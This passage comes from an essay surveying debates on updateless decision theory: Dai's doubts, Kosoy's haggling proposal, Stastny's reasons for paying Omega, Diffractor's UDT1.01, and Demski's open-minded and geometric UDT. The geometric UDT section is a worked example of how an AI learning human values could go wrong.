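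The remaining two are about how an agent connects her decision with everything else. UDT assumes that she has her own source code and her inputs as strings of symbols, which makes her correlation with another agent a well-defined mathematical question. People have neither, and Dai did not know how they should reason about such correlations. No one had settled whether an agent should use logical conditionals or logical counterfactuals, or shown that either leads to reasonable decisions.

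One reader thought the hidden CDT agents were not a serious objection to UDT, because an agent always benefits when others believe their choices are linked with its own and it knows they are not, just as it benefits from cheating undetected. Dai replied that a CDT agent in this position has a good reason not to become more like a UDT agent. This weakens the case for UDT, which had relied heavily on the claim that agents following other theories would want to switch.

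Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, was more hopeful. She argued that no theory can do best everywhere, and gave the example of a game of chicken against a rock that always goes straight, where any sane agent swerves. Two copies of an ideal agent playing each other can do no better than toss a coin for who swerves, so the rock does better against the ideal agent than the ideal agent does against itself. Dai replied that the example did not seem to raise the same puzzle, because a rock is not a decision theory.

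Kosoy also sketched an unpublished theory of "haggling", in which each agent starts by demanding the best payoff it could get and gradually lowers its demand until some group of agents can guarantee what they are all asking for. She compared it to "modal UDT", a program that starts from the best outcome and works downwards until it can prove that some act secures the outcome it is considering. In the three-player version of Dai's game, identical hagglers all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate, and if all three go at very different speeds, they may all defect. Kosoy first claimed that such agents always reach an outcome that no agent can improve on without making another worse off. She found that this was wrong while working out her answer to Dai, and apologised for sharing the idea half-baked.

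Kosoy still thought that progress since 2009 had shown UDT to be "morally" correct, meaning that its intuition and many of its recommendations are justified even though none of the old formal versions is right. Dai was not persuaded. In his experience, an approach that looks close to solving a philosophical problem usually runs into many new ones. He admitted that this scepticism had once badly misled him, when Satoshi Nakamoto contacted him about Bitcoin and he paid little attention. Kosoy's theory of physical agents also has a problem fitting human beings. One way to make it fit would be to accept that experiences worse than death do not matter, a solution she says she does not like at all.

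Dai also suggested that MIRI had made a mistake in presenting FDT as a clear advance. He thought philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of work turned one big open problem into many. Schwarz's referee report partly supports this, since his most damaging complaint was about a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares had called an open problem. Dai soon decided he had probably been unfair, because he could not remember objecting when MIRI sent him drafts. Early on, UDT had seemed to solve several puzzles at once, and nobody knew how long the others would stay open. LessWrong's list of posts on UDT, which runs into 2026, has none by Dai after this one.

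### Should an agent ignore what it has learned?

Stastny asks why an agent who was not born updateless should become so, given that it sometimes means doing what looks bad by her present lights. He finds four possible reasons. They lead to different behaviour when Omega asks for its $100, particularly if Omega uses a digit of pi in place of a coin:

| Reason to pay | Does it work if she never had a chance to commit? | Does it work for a digit of pi? |
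|---|---|---|
| She committed herself earlier | No | Only if she did not know the digit when she committed |
| She cares what happens in the world where Omega would have paid | Yes, if she thinks that such a world exists | No, unless she cares about impossible worlds |
| She may be a simulation that Omega is using to predict her | Yes | Unclear |
| Every theory that updates goes wrong somewhere | Yes | Depends on which prior she adopts |

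The reason in the top row requires the least of her. She foresees that she will meet problems she can't list in advance, so she commits now to doing whatever she would have wanted to commit to. What the commitment covers depends on the theory she held when she made it. Suppose Omega made its prediction before she committed. If she followed CDT when she committed, she won't pay, because her commitment can't have caused the prediction. If she followed EDT, she may pay, because her commitment is evidence about the prediction.

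One recent proposal is that LessWrong theories such as UDT and FDT have only ever described which commitments an agent should make, not which choices are rational. On this view, "commitment theory" would be a better name for the subject. In MacAskill's example, someone who has made the general commitment takes the box with the bomb to honor it, and she can agree with him that the act is bad for her. A causal decision theorist could accept nearly all of this, since she already thinks it can be rational to commit to an irrational act.

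The proposal removes much of the dispute over the word "rational" but leaves the open problems unsolved. The agent still needs to know what would have followed from each commitment, which requires the missing account of logical counterfactuals. The proposal also gives her no reason to pay if she meets Omega before committing to anything. Its supporters answer that nobody has been predicting people in enough detail for this to matter. That is plausible for humans, but less so for a program whose developers can run old copies of it.

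Those who care about the other world don't need a commitment, but they have difficulty with mathematical facts. Once the agent knows that the trillionth digit of pi is even, she knows that it is odd in no possible world, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to have preferences about what happens in such a world. The simulation argument, which Finney had used in 2002, works even for a follower of CDT, but it depends on what Omega simulates. Omega might predict an agent who wants paperclips by simulating a copy who wants staplers, and then neither would have a reason to help the other. Stastny thinks that most of the support for UDT comes from the last row, because theories that update seem to need dubious assumptions about which copy one is likely to be. But an agent who adopts UDT for this reason still has to choose a prior, with no guidance on which to choose.

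He concludes that there may be no compelling reason to be updateless about logical facts known from the start. In a repeated version of the problem, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, always because of the same digit. Paying is worth an average of $4,950 each time under a prior that gave the digit even odds, so a follower of UDT pays every week forever. After a year she has lost $5,200 for the sake of a world that was logically impossible.

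A reader of Stastny's essay offered a defence involving three agents: one who knows that the digit is odd, one who knows that it is even, and one who does not know. The ignorant agent has reason to bargain with both of the others, since either might be real for all she knows. The agent who knows that the digit is odd may care about the ignorant agent's bargains, and so, indirectly, about the agent whose world is impossible. This explains how a link to an impossible world could arise, but not why the agent who knows should honour a bargain made in ignorance, unless she had committed herself to it.

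*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of problem. In the first, the agent herself gains by deciding from an earlier point of view. In the second, which includes counterfactual mugging, the gains go to possible selves she no longer believes in. Updatelessness is easier to accept in the first kind. Drescher's puzzle about an agent who simulates her predictor appears to belong there, because the agent who disregards the simulation gets the million dollars. A designer could want an AI to be updateless in such problems but not want it to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging.

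### UDT for a computer with limits

No one can run UDT1.1, even if they accept it. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) planned ten posts that would adapt the theory to an agent with limited computing power, with an algorithm in the eighth. Kosoy's co-author Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, had joined Abram Demski and Martín Soto's effort to turn UDT into an algorithm that people could prove things about.

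The first post of *UDT1.01* explains how bad the problem is. An agent that sees one of two things at each step, and can respond in one of two ways, can find itself in 1,023 different positions over ten steps. It therefore has 2^1023 possible policies, or about 10^308. No shortcut helps in general, because for any policy, some environment rewards that policy and punishes every other. Diffractor thinks earlier research stalled at this problem.

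Diffractor argued that UDT1.1 only seems to do without learning. To compare policies, an agent must already know how the world would respond to each one, and UDT1.1 assumes that knowledge is in the agent's prior, with no account of where it came from. In learning theory, no method does well in every possible environment, so researchers pick a class of environments with enough structure for an agent to learn. Diffractor wanted to do the same for predictors. An agent might then learn from experience who can predict it, how well, and which commitments are beneficial.

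UDT1.01 goes back to choosing each act separately, which loses some of the coordination that UDT1.1 had gained. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent sees a coin toss and then chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Under UDT1.1 she always takes the $20, but under the original UDT1.0 she takes the $10 if she treats her other choice as independent and thinks it more than two-thirds likely to be $10. UDT1.01 aims for a policy that no single change would improve, in the hope that such policies are usually good enough.

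It also has to deal with what Diffractor calls unplanned observations, those for which the agent did not or could not write down a response in advance. The agent can leave these decisions to her later self, who will know more. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, names the "most critical and dubious assumption" behind this, which is that an act will look at least as good to her later self, on average, as it does to her now. The assumption fails if she expects her later judgement to be bad. It also fails if an opponent can see a commitment she makes now but cannot predict what she will do later, in which case she should commit immediately.

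LessWrong's list has only the first five posts, not the eighth, with the algorithm. So for now, UDT1.01 has a convincing account of what went wrong, but the fix is unfinished.

### Can an updateless agent learn what people want?

Demski has kept working on the same weakness. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong page that he last edited in May 2026, says that UDT works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gave high probability, but that it "in some senses, does not learn". Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed the remedy in the page's title in 2023. It lets some of the agent's probabilities change without letting her update fully on what she sees. In the discussion of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), one of the three explained that the agent could revise her prior when she becomes aware of a new possibility or thinks harder about how anyone should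 choose a prior.

The issue matters for alignment because many researchers expect an AI to learn human values by observing people. *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) considers an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. It will learn which they value within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans want rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies. Making whatever humans want is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. A follower of UDT1.1 chooses to find out what humans want, which is the desired result.

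Now suppose that each hypothesis is what Demski calls a "nosy neighbor". If humans value puppies, they value them equally in the real world and in the world where humans turned out to prefer rainbows. The sums change:

| Policy | Value if humans want rainbows | Value if humans want puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
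| Make what humans turn out to want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The AI always makes rainbows, even when it can see that humans want puppies. Demski does not think designers can simply rule such values out, because human values may be like this.

His solution treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. It guarantees each one what it would get from an ordinary AI that updates, here 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. The AI then looks for the policy that maximises the product of their gains above that level. In this example no policy gives both hypotheses more, so the AI cannot sacrifice the puppies to raise the average.

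A reader objected that if humans really are indifferent between worlds under both hypotheses, rainbows are the right answer, since they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this would be true if an even split were the best description of what humans want. But if the split only expresses doubt about which of the two they want, he argued, always making rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. They disagree about whether an agent should maximise its own estimate of value or protect people against errors in that estimate, and neither position follows from the mathematics.

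Demski himself points out a flaw. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, any gain under one is a loss under the other, so the product of the gains can never rise above zero. A single such pair leaves the AI with no incentive to improve outcomes under the other hypotheses. He expects this problem to be common when the hypotheses come from machine learning, where the range of possible values may be so broad that every hypothesis has an opposite. He suggests that the AI might then bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which somebody would have to choose so that it almost certainly includes what humans value.
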